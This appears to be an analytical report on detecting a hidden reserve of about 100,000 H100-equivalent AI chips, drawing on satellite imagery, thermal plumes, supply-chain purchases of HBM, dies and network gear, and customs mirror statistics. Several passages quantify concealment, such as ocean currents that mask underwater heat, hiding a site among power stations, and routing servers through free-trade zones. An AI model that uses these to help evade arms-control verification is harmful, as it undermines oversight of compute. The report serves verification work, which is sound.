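Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one building in Google's Omaha data centre. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's figure. At 30 MW per tower, the reserve would need about five such towers, or more if its owner wanted spares.

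However, the match only checks the towers' capacity, not the load inside. Epoch AI separately estimates 79 MW of IT power per building at Omaha, far below 210.5 MW. Google may have installed a large margin, or the towers may serve more than one building. An analyst who assumed that each building fully used the towers beside it would overestimate how many computers it held.

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be as much as twice or half the model's figure. Epoch AI found smaller errors in practice, with the model's results falling between 77 and 118 percent of other estimates where these were available. The researchers had adjusted the model using the same data, though, so this range probably understates its error. Epoch AI says, more cautiously, that 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

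For a reserve with 127.5 MW of servers, an estimate that is off by up to a factor of 1.4 could fall anywhere from 91 to 179 MW. Converting power into chips adds more uncertainty, because the power per H100-equivalent varies between buildings. It is 1.98 kW in the first Omaha building and 0.71 kW in the third, so the range would become 46,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector could use the fans to conclude that a site was large enough to hold the reserve, but not to check whether a declaration of 90,000 H100-equivalents should have been 100,000.

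Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The machines were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings cause the opposite problem because they have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover them. These buildings are an exception to the rule that large AI sites have conspicuous cooling, although the researchers expect the design to become less practical as racks use more power.

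Even a correct count of cooling equipment shows a site's capacity, not how much of it is in use. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. An ordinary photograph can't show how fast the fans are turning, but thermal images could help by showing which chillers are warm.

### Recognising a site and finding one

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested ordinary satellite images on two known sites, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Ajman site had a planned capacity of 100 MW, close to what the reserve would need. Two cases are too few to measure how often this method succeeds, but they show what an analyst can learn from such images.

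Khazna, the company in charge of the Ajman site, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Free images with 10-metre pixels had shown the site's outline on 14 October 2024, the day before Khazna announced the project. In May 2024, little was visible except fenced construction yards and storage units, which could have belonged to almost any project.

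At Colossus, the analyst identified cooling towers, air-cooled chillers and three substations. The utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, so she inferred about the same for another of similar size. The utility later confirmed this. Epoch AI's cooling method gave roughly 200 to 500 MW for the site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The analyst had helped annotate Epoch AI's images, so this is not a fully independent check of the method.

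The report concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding data centres whose locations are unknown. Analysts can generally identify the main features with 50-centimetre pixels, but they need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Water-cooled chillers are often indoors, and substations in hot countries may be too. A recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars, which matters little to an intelligence agency but limits independent researchers.

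Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of an image classifier comes closer to measuring detection, because the classifier has to tell data centres from other buildings. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below (1.2, 0.5, 3.2 and 0.5 MW). A change at around 10 MW makes physical sense, because cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small.

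Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the sample size or the number of false alarms, and both are needed to judge the classifier. If Clymer tested 10 large sites and found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 100 sites, the limit would be about 3 percent. False alarms matter even more in a national search. The United States has almost 6 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce nearly 6,000 false leads.

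The reserve should be easier to recognise than a 10 MW site because it would need far more cooling than an office of the same size. At the same density, it would occupy about 20,000 square metres. A large office of that size needs roughly 2 MW of cooling, or 0.1 kW per square metre, while the reserve would need more than 50 times as much. The presence of a cooling tower would not be enough to identify it, since 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one.

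### Why 15 percent coverage is not a detection rate

Epoch AI's map of data centres is the largest public exercise of this kind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched it with 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. Epoch AI rounded that share to 15 percent. The figure measures the map's coverage at launch and does not mean that satellites miss the other 85 percent of the world's AI chips.

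Epoch AI had not searched for most of the other chips. It focused on the largest sites, began with the United States, and generally left out data centres that opened before 2024. Chips in smaller or older buildings and in most other countries therefore lowered its coverage, whether or not a search could have found them. So did chips that customers had received but not yet installed.

Coverage has risen as the researchers have added sites to the map, which now includes 96. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Much of this tripling in coverage came from extending the search to more places, so it is weak evidence of how easily satellites can find a data centre.

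The figure could also make detection look too easy, because the owner of a hidden reserve would not provide the first clue. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases, and only then looks for it in satellite images. For example, the researchers already knew that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, when they looked for freshly cleared land there, found likely buildings, and compared them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

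Analysts mostly study cooling equipment after they have found a site. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team focuses on it because it is a useful guide to power consumption. The equipment is therefore valuable for measuring a site, but it is unclear how often an analyst would notice it without a tip.

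A trial could measure how well analysts detect data centres from above. Someone with a confidential list of data centres could give analysts a mix of regions that contain them and regions that don't, without revealing the sites' locations. The results would give a detection probability and a false alarm rate, but only for data centres that nobody had tried to hide.

### Underground, underwater and among factories

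A site hidden underground still has to get its heat out, because rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb it for long. The reserve's heat output over a year would warm about 80 million cubic metres of rock by 20 degrees, or a cube 430 metres on each side. Heat spreads only about six metres into rock in a year, so the owner would need a very large network of tunnels to reach that much rock.

The practical choices are to blow the heat out or pump it away. Air that warms by 15 degrees would have to flow at about 6,000 cubic metres a second. If it left at 10 metres a second, the exhaust openings would total about 600 square metres. These could resemble the vents of a mine or a road tunnel, but they would be warm day and night. Archived images would also show excavated rock, access roads and power equipment, and an analyst can go back to them after receiving a tip.

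A site cooled with river or sea water doesn't need fans or towers that would be visible from above. Removing 110 MW of heat would take about 2.6 cubic metres of water a second if the water warmed by 10 degrees, so the site would need a large intake, pumps and pipes. The heat would raise the temperature of a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second by only about a quarter of a degree once the water had mixed. A satellite might see the warmer plume near the outlet, but probably not much farther downstream.

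Nuclear power stations release enough heat to make a plume easy to see. Teague and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed 2006 study that used satellites to follow warm water for up to 100 kilometres from the Younggwang plant in South Korea. The plant generated about 5,900 MW of electricity. A nuclear station typically releases about twice as much energy in heat as it produces in electricity, so Younggwang gave off roughly 100 times the reserve's heat, all at a single point on the surface.

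Teague and colleagues examined a more extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed. They assumed 150 to 200 MW of heat and asked how fast the current must be to keep the surface from warming by more than 0.3 degrees, which is within the sea's natural variation. For 200 MW spread across a width of 100 metres and mixed through the top 10 metres of water, the answer is about 0.17 metres a second:

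200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J/m³ per °C × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Coastal currents are usually fast enough that a satellite probably wouldn't detect the cluster. At 110 MW, the current needed to avoid detection falls to about 0.09 metres a second. The heat would be much easier to detect in a calm lake. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 MW would warm a lake with very slow circulation by about 0.7 degrees if the heat mixes through 35 metres of water, and by about 2.4 degrees if it stays in the top 10 metres.

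They still consider an underwater site unlikely. Large training runs need constant repairs, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed pod. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Building the site would also be conspicuous, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can follow them by radar and tracking signals. If the owner finished the work before an agreement began, though, analysts might not have been watching the ships.

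They judge that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier than hiding it underground or underwater, because deliveries and staff look normal and the owner can make repairs. Waste heat from heavy industry can also mask the data centre's heat. A 1,000 MW coal or nuclear station gives off between 1,000 and 2,000 MW of waste heat, so the reserve would add only 5 to 11 percent, which may be less than the day-to-day variation in the station's output. The owner might even use existing cooling towers.

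This arrangement works best against a distant observer who looks only once. Sharp thermal images can separate one building from another within a plant, as SatVu's picture of Rockdale did within a mine. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) also says that HotSat-2 recorded activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. Inspectors could also look for heat that persists when a factory closes for maintenance. Its furnaces and process buildings cool over the following days, while a building full of working chips stays warm.

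## Purchases of memory, networking and power equipment

Suppliers' records can provide evidence of a hidden reserve even when its chips are switched off. Purchases of chip components, such as processor dies and memory, limit how many chips a party could have made. Purchases of switches, cooling units, transformers and backup generators suggest that somebody is assembling a site where chips can run together. Component purchases are most useful as evidence when the suspected party designs its own chips, because a party that buys finished chips doesn't need to buy their components.

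### From parts to a ceiling on chips

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. One or more processor dies do the arithmetic. In most leading designs they sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory on a base with very fine wiring. If an analyst knows how many of one part a party has bought, the ceiling on the number of working chips is:

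Chips = parts bought × packaging yield ÷ parts per chip

The packaging yield is the share of packages that work. A failed package usually wastes the dies and memory inside it.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory in five stacks of 16 GB, so a reserve of 100,000 H100s contains 500,000 stacks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, packages the H100 using a mature process for which Epoch AI gives yields of 95 to 99 percent. At those yields, making the reserve would take between 505,000 and 526,000 stacks.

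An inspector would start from the memory purchases. If a party bought 600,000 16 GB memory stacks, it could have made at most 120,000 H100s, or 114,000 to 119,000 after packaging losses. If it set aside 10 percent of the stacks as spares or for other products, such as specialised network processors, the range falls to 103,000 to 107,000.

Not knowing which chip the party is making causes a much larger error. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, has 128 GB of memory, or eight of these stacks. The same 600,000 stacks would be enough for 75,000 910Cs before losses, and 60,000 at the 80 percent yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei. One 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s, based on Epoch AI's figures, so the ceiling is only about 47,000 H100-equivalents. The type of memory can help narrow down which chip is being made. For example, Huawei's newer 950DT needs stacks of at least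 24 GB, so 16 GB stacks could not be used to make it.

The ceiling also applies only to chips that use HBM. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 units of another model, the 950PR, in 2026. Epoch AI thinks this model uses slower, more widely available memory. Those chips would equal about 380,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times the reserve, and a calculation based on HBM purchases would include none of them.

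Timing can create a gap between parts bought and chips sold even when no chips are hidden. Epoch AI assumes that memory enters the packaging process about eight weeks before the finished chip is sold, but chips can wait much longer than that for a sale. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval. An H200 has the same peak computing rate as an H100, so this ordinary stock was seven times the size of the reserve.

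### How few companies make the parts

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC dominates advanced packaging with its CoWoS process. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), manufacturers use HBM and CoWoS almost exclusively for AI, while advanced processor wafers also go into phones, personal computers and network equipment.

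An unexplained order for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much better evidence of AI chips than an unexplained order for advanced processor wafers. In 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four companies' AI chips did.

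Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor new production and, in the worst case, to halt it. Inspectors who could read the sales ledgers of three memory makers and one packaging company would see most of the relevant trade. The public must estimate that trade from company revenue and analysts' reports, and these estimates are too rough to reveal a reserve of this size.

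At $15 per GB, the memory in a reserve of 100,000 H100s would cost $120 million. That is about 1 percent of world HBM sales in the last quarter of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at $11.2 billion. The reserve would also need little packaging capacity. About 40,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips provide the same computing capacity as 100,000 H100s. At Nvidia's 2025 average of roughly 12 chips per wafer, they would need about 3,300 CoWoS wafers, which TSMC could process in about a day and a half at its end-of-2025 capacity.

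However, public estimates can reveal a much larger stockpile. Epoch AI compares the world's supply of HBM with the amount the four American designers used. In the last quarter of 2024, it could not attribute about $2.65 billion of the supply, or 36 percent, to any of them. The unexplained share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. Unused supply, other chip designers and errors in the model contribute to the unexplained share, but its sudden rise and fall match reports that Chinese companies were buying memory before American export controls took effect.

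### Huawei's store of unfinished chips

Huawei accumulated both processor dies and memory. Export controls barred TSMC from making Huawei's AI processors, but Huawei obtained them through intermediaries. Epoch AI values the purchase at about $500 million and says it went through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that has denied doing business with Huawei.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of more than 2.9 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so these estimates allow for 1 million or 1.45 million 910Cs before losses. According to TrendForce,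 a market research firm, industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. That would leave between 750,000 and 1.1 million working chips.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in December 2024, between the announcement of the controls on 2 December and the compliance deadline on 31 December. Epoch AI values the December shipments at $1.3–1.7 billion, which would explain at least half of the unattributed supply in that quarter. The two methods support each other because one starts from shipments to China and the other from HBM that American designers did not use.

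Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found dies from TSMC and an older generation of memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Taking chips apart can confirm the suppliers, but a few samples can't show how many parts remain in storage.

Thirteen million memory stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs before losses. The dies from TSMC would be enough for at most 1.45 million, so they would have set the limit if Huawei had no other source. But Huawei also gets dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, so memory became the scarcer part. A party can make only as many chips as its scarcest part allows, so analysts need an estimate for each part.

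Epoch AI estimates how much of the memory stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026. The table gives its calculation in 16 GB stacks.

| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80 percent | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

At an 80 percent yield, the remaining stacks would make 280,000 910Cs, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than twice the reserve in the running case, and even a perfect count of finished chips would include none of it. If Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025, as Epoch AI assumes, it used less of the stockpile that year, and the total rises to 430,000 chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

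The remainder is much less certain than the original stockpile because it is a fairly small difference between two large estimates. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80 percent, it would have enough left for only 150,000 910Cs, compared with 410,000 if it received 90 percent. These results differ by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or twice the reserve. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025.

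Parts are easier to hide than finished servers. A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 127,000 Huawei 910Cs. To make them at an 80 percent yield, Huawei would need about 1.3 million memory stacks and 320,000 dies, roughly a tenth of the estimated totals that it and other Chinese companies acquired. Each stack measures 11 by 11 millimetres and is less than a millimetre high, so all the stacks would take up at most about 0.15 cubic metres without packaging and could fit in a van even in protective trays.

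The owner would then need time on a packaging line to turn the parts into chips. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's production allows one to four weeks to test and cut the processor wafers, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final tests. Huawei may be slower, but a party with a packaging line available could probably start producing chips within a few months. An agreement that covers only finished chips would let that party hold the parts legally until it assembled them, so negotiators would also need to require declarations of dies and HBM.

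Inspectors would need suppliers' records from before negotiations over an AI agreement began, because the talks would give the parties advance notice and more reason to stockpile. Leaks gave similar notice of US export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, plans for those controls leaked nearly six months before the United States enacted them.

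### When the parts come from Chinese factories

Researchers could estimate these stockpiles largely because the sellers were in Taiwan and South Korea, but China is now expanding its own production. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC will supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese factories could provide the memory for the whole reserve in one year without creating any foreign sales records.

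For now, the scarcity of memory would make a reserve of AI chips harder to hide. Enough memory for 100,000 H100-equivalents would take more than four-fifths of Huawei's domestic HBM in 2026, and other customers would notice how few 950DT chips reached the market. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 domestic memory will support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year at Huawei alone. The same reserve would then take only about a tenth of the supply, and its owner could explain the missing memory as low yields or ordinary stock.

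The processor dies would be even easier to hide. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Huawei also doesn't have to send parts to TSMC for packaging, because China has an established packaging industry led by companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

Foreign analysts can still estimate production from factory capacity, but with much less precision. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026. When Epoch AI converts these figures into chips, it treats them as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Analysts who got the timing wrong could easily miss the entire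 reserve or infer one that didn't exist.

Purchases of factory machinery give earlier warning. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond chips together, reports its Chinese sales every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But the sales figures don't show which products the machines will make or how well they will work, so the figures are evidence of future capacity rather than of hidden chips.

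### Transceivers and switches

Large training runs need a fast network between servers. Each optical link in that network needs a transceiver at both ends, which is a plug-in module that converts electrical signals into light for a fibre-optic cable and back. An H100 server usually has one 400-gigabit network port for each of its eight chips. In a network with three layers of switches and full speed throughout, each chip adds one link from its server to the first layer, one from the first layer to the second, and one from the second to the third. If all these links are optical, each chip needs six 400-gigabit transceivers. The reserve would need 600,000 transceivers and about 7,800 64-port switches.

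However, a buyer of 600,000 transceivers could have more than 100,000 chips. If the buyer uses copper cables between the servers and the first switches, each chip needs only four transceivers, and the purchase would be enough for 150,000 chips. With fewer links between the upper switches, it would be enough for even more. But if the buyer kept 5 percent as spares and put half of the rest in ordinary data centres, the remaining transceivers would be enough for only 47,500 chips in the six-per-chip design.

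Huawei's designs have yet another ratio of transceivers to chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 chips across 16 racks at 400 gigabytes a second per chip, according to Epoch AI. Carrying that much data between racks would take eight 400-gigabit links per chip, or 16 transceivers. The same 600,000 transceivers would connect 37,500 chips, or about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's recent systems connect 72 chips within a rack by copper cable rather than optical transceivers. Many finished AI models can run on a single rack or even a single server, so an owner could run them on a large reserve of chips with very few transceivers. A transceiver count therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the number of chips, as a memory count does for chips that can't work without HBM. It is more useful as a sign of how the owner intends to use the chips.

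The supply of network equipment is also much less concentrated. Dozens of companies make optical transceivers, including several of the largest in China, and telephone companies and ordinary cloud providers buy them too. Fast switch chips come from fewer companies, mainly Broadcom and Nvidia, but many manufacturers build switches around them. Epoch AI's data on chip components leave out networking, cooling and power equipment, so analysts can't calculate an unexplained remainder for these goods as they can for HBM.

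### Generators, transformers and cooling units

Electrical equipment is even harder to connect to AI. The reserve would need roughly 50 to 60 backup generators of 2.5 to 3 MW each to cover its full load, but hospitals, factories and ordinary data centres buy the same models, and manufacturers in many countries make them. The same is true of chillers and most transformers. Purchases of all this equipment are also a poorer guide than memory purchases to the number of chips, because power use per chip varies so much.

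These purchases are more informative together than separately. A hospital might buy several generators and chillers but would have no use for hundreds of thousands of fast transceivers. If one buyer ordered all three and had no declared site, inspectors would have good reason to ask where the equipment went. An owner could split the orders among contractors and shell companies, and inspectors would then need delivery addresses or payment records to link them. Customs records could help with imported equipment but not with equipment made domestically.

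### Why a stored reserve needs no network

Stored chips exchange no data, so their owner can put off buying network equipment, as well as cooling and power equipment. Inspectors would see a gap between the parts bought and the chips declared, but no sign that anyone was assembling a cluster. A lack of network purchases is therefore evidence against a new training site, but only very weak evidence against a reserve in storage.

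An owner who later wanted to train a model with the chips would need to obtain the missing equipment. Large power transformers take so long to arrive that ordering them would give inspectors a long warning. Transceivers and switches usually arrive much sooner, so ordering them would give less warning. The owner could also buy network equipment in advance and store it with the chips. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei is already stockpiling switches that TSMC makes for it through shell companies.

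Equipment purchases would give little warning if the owner of an existing data centre replaced its declared chips with hidden ones. The hidden chips could use the same power supply and cooling system, and often much of the same network. Inspectors would have to check the serial numbers of the chips in the racks to detect the change.

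## Customs records and mirror trade statistics

Most leading AI chips cross several borders before they reach a data centre, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other companies build them into servers elsewhere. Each crossing creates documents in at least two countries.

### What a shipment leaves behind

An international shipment of servers normally produces four kinds of document.

| Document | What it records | Who usually keeps a copy |
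|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | Seller, buyer, description, quantity, price | Both companies, their banks, customs |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Shipper, recipient, route, number of packages, weight | Airline or shipping line, freight forwarder |
| Customs declaration | Tariff code, value, weight, origin, destination | Customs services at both ends |
| Export permit and end-user statement | The controlled item, who will use it and where | Exporter, licensing agency |

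An air waybill is an airline's receipt for cargo, and a bill of lading is the equivalent for sea freight. The shipper named on either may be a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, so the document may not reveal the real seller.

The reserve of 100,000 H100s would generate a lot of this paperwork. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an American indictment that values one shipment of 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, the reserve's 12,500 eight-chip servers would cost about $3.5 billion. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kg, so 12,500 of them would weigh about 1,600 tonnes without packaging. Moving them by air would take at least 16 flights at 100 tonnes per flight.

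Customs officers can use weight and value together to check a vague description. These AI servers cost about $2,200 a kilogram, while an ordinary $10,000 server that weighs 25 kg costs $400 a kilogram. An officer who sees "computer parts" declared at the higher figure has a reason to open the crate. The exporter can avoid this by understating the value, but then the declaration won't match the bank payment.

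### Why tariff codes don't isolate AI chips

Customs services classify goods by tariff code. Nearly all countries use the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits are common to every member and each country can add more. Complete servers are generally classified under 8471.50, which covers the processing units of computers. Accelerators mounted on boards are often classified under 8473.30, which covers computer parts and accessories, and separate processor chips under 8542.31.

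Each of these codes covers far more than AI hardware. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) puts Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of its most advanced chips, under 8471.50.0150. *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026), issued three days later, gives the same ten-digit code to a much more ordinary product. The agency's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) assigns an AI accelerator that plugs into a host server to 8473.30, the code for parts, which also covers computer cases and motherboards.

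Export controls cover a much narrower range of products because they are based on performance. According to a charging document from the U.S. Department of Justice, American controls apply to data-centre chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

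Exporters use a control number as well as a tariff code for goods covered by export controls. NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* page gives both for the products it lists. An official who can search declarations by control number can therefore identify AI chips fairly easily, if exporters enter the number honestly. Published trade statistics usually include only the tariff code. A government could add digits to the tariff code to separate AI accelerators from other computers in its own trade statistics, without waiting for every other country to agree.

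### Public, commercial and confidential records

Anyone can download monthly trade totals by tariff code and partner country from national statistics offices or from Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database. These totals don't name companies. Researchers buy records of individual shipments from commercial data firms, whose coverage varies a lot by country. The United States, for example, releases cargo manifests for ships but not for aircraft, and AI servers often travel by air.

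Descriptions in commercial records also vary in detail. Some records, such as those used in International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*, identify the chips. They show that Aivres, a Californian server maker with a Chinese parent, exported at least $5.6 billion of equipment to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The records don't establish that any of these computers went on to China illegally.

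Other records are much less detailed. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* covers a company that advertised 80 of these servers to Russian customers in October 2026. The research firm WireScreen found records of the company sending servers and semiconductors to Russia. The records didn't identify the maker of the processors, so WireScreen couldn't confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips.

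Governments normally keep complete customs declarations and permits to themselves, so officials can compare the tariff code, weight, origin and permit for a single shipment, while an outside researcher may have only a short description. Governments can also create records by requiring permits. TechRadar reports that, from 19 November 2026, a US rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to or moved within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. An honest owner moving chips between two of these countries would then also leave a record with the US government.

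### Comparing the two sides of a trade

Mirror trade statistics are the exporter's and the importer's separate records of the same trade. A gap between them may mean that goods went somewhere other than the declared destination. *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* (Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier, 2023) traces the method to the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who used it in 1964 to estimate customs fraud in Turkey. Customs services now use it to choose which importers to audit. One service reported that audits prompted by mirror gaps accounted for 15 percent of the unpaid duties it recovered after goods had cleared customs.

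Exporters usually report the value of goods without international transport, while importers add freight and insurance. The comparison therefore needs an adjustment:

Gap = exports reported by A to B − imports reported by B from A ÷ (1 + freight and insurance share)

In a hypothetical example, Country A reports $20 billion of exports to Country B under code 8471.50 in one year. Country B reports $16.58 billion of imports from A, including freight and insurance worth 0.5 percent of the goods' value. Without those costs, the imports are worth $16.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion less than A's reported exports. The gap equals the cost of the reserve's servers, so an analyst might think the whole reserve had gone missing in transit.

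The analyst then looks for innocent explanations.

| Invented example | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Gap after removing freight and insurance | 3.5 |
| Servers made in Country C, which B records as imports from C | −1.8 |
| Servers in B's free-trade zones, which B's statistics leave out | −0.9 |
| Net effect of servers still on the way at the end of the year | −0.5 |
| Unexplained | 0.3 |

The remaining $0.3 billion would pay for about 8,600 of the reserve's 100,000 chips. Even this is weak evidence, because the adjustments are estimates. If the correct figure for servers from Country C is $2.1 billion, not $1.8 billion, the remainder is zero.

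The adjustments can also hide diversion. Free-trade zones are a common place to redirect goods, so an analyst who subtracts everything that entered one may subtract the smuggled servers too. Geourjon and colleagues treat a gap only as a reason to investigate, and don't regard fraud as certain until a formal check confirms it.

### Innocent gaps and their size

Freight and insurance add a smaller percentage to the price of AI servers than to that of most goods. Flying a 130 kg server at $10 a kilogram would cost $1,300, less than 0.5 percent of its price. An analyst who applied a general freight and insurance allowance of 6 percent to $20 billion of servers would misstate the value of the trade by about $1.1 billion, nearly a third of the reserve's cost.

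Time lags are also fairly small for goods that travel by air. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) estimates that delays affected only 0.5 percent of Canada's imports from China in 2016, and most of those came by sea. But goods can wait in customs warehouses for months, and a short delay matters more when trade surges suddenly. If a country exports $2 billion of chips in one month and a tenth of them arrive the next month, the monthly export and import figures will differ by $200 million.

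Indirect trade causes much larger gaps. In the same UN example, Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. Goods worth $20.6 billion had reached Canada through other countries, mainly the United States, which is enough to explain nearly all of the $21.3 billion difference without any smuggling.

These gaps arise because importers record where goods were made, while exporters record the last known destination. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) gives an example from the semiconductor trade. The United States imports chips and re-exports some to Mexico. It counts these as exports to Mexico, but Mexico attributes them to the countries that made them. In 2024 the two countries' figures differed by about $10.2 billion, nearly three times the cost of the reserve's servers.

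Origin rules have a similar effect on finished AI systems. The American ruling on the GB300 treats a rack assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese processor trays as Taiwanese for trade duties. If import statistics follow the same rule, the United States records the rack as an import from Taiwan, even though Mexico recorded it as an export to the United States and Taiwan recorded the trays as exports to Mexico.

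Countries can also give the same product different codes. HMRC, the British tax authority, put a rack server under 8471.90 in *Information for ruling 600012079* (2024), while American officials use 8471.50 for the servers described above. A shipment between the two countries could therefore produce a shortfall under one code and a surplus under the other. Adding related codes removes this problem, but the total then includes even more ordinary computers.

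The OECD publishes a database that corrects for many of these differences and covers about 200 economies up to 2024. Only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, so the OECD infers much of the rest from patterns in other countries' figures. These corrections make the data better for studying ordinary trade, but they could conceal diversion, because the method may reclassify smuggled goods as normal re-exports. An analyst looking for hidden chips should also examine the uncorrected figures.

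### From Taiwan to China through trading hubs

Suppose a smuggler sends servers from Taiwan to Malaysia, then through Hong Kong to mainland China. Taiwan records exports to Malaysia. If the servers never leave the free-trade zone at the Malaysian airport, Malaysia's import figures may not include them. If the Chinese importer declares them accurately, China records an import of Taiwanese goods, but Taiwan has no matching export to China. An analyst would see Malaysia reporting fewer imports from Taiwan than Taiwan's export records show, and China reporting more.

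Ordinary trade through these hubs creates the same pattern on a much larger scale. The OECD estimates that re-exports make up roughly 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports. Taiwan is one of the main sources of these re-exports, mainland China is one of the main destinations, and computing equipment is one of the largest categories. A few billion dollars of diverted servers would be difficult to distinguish from this trade using totals alone.

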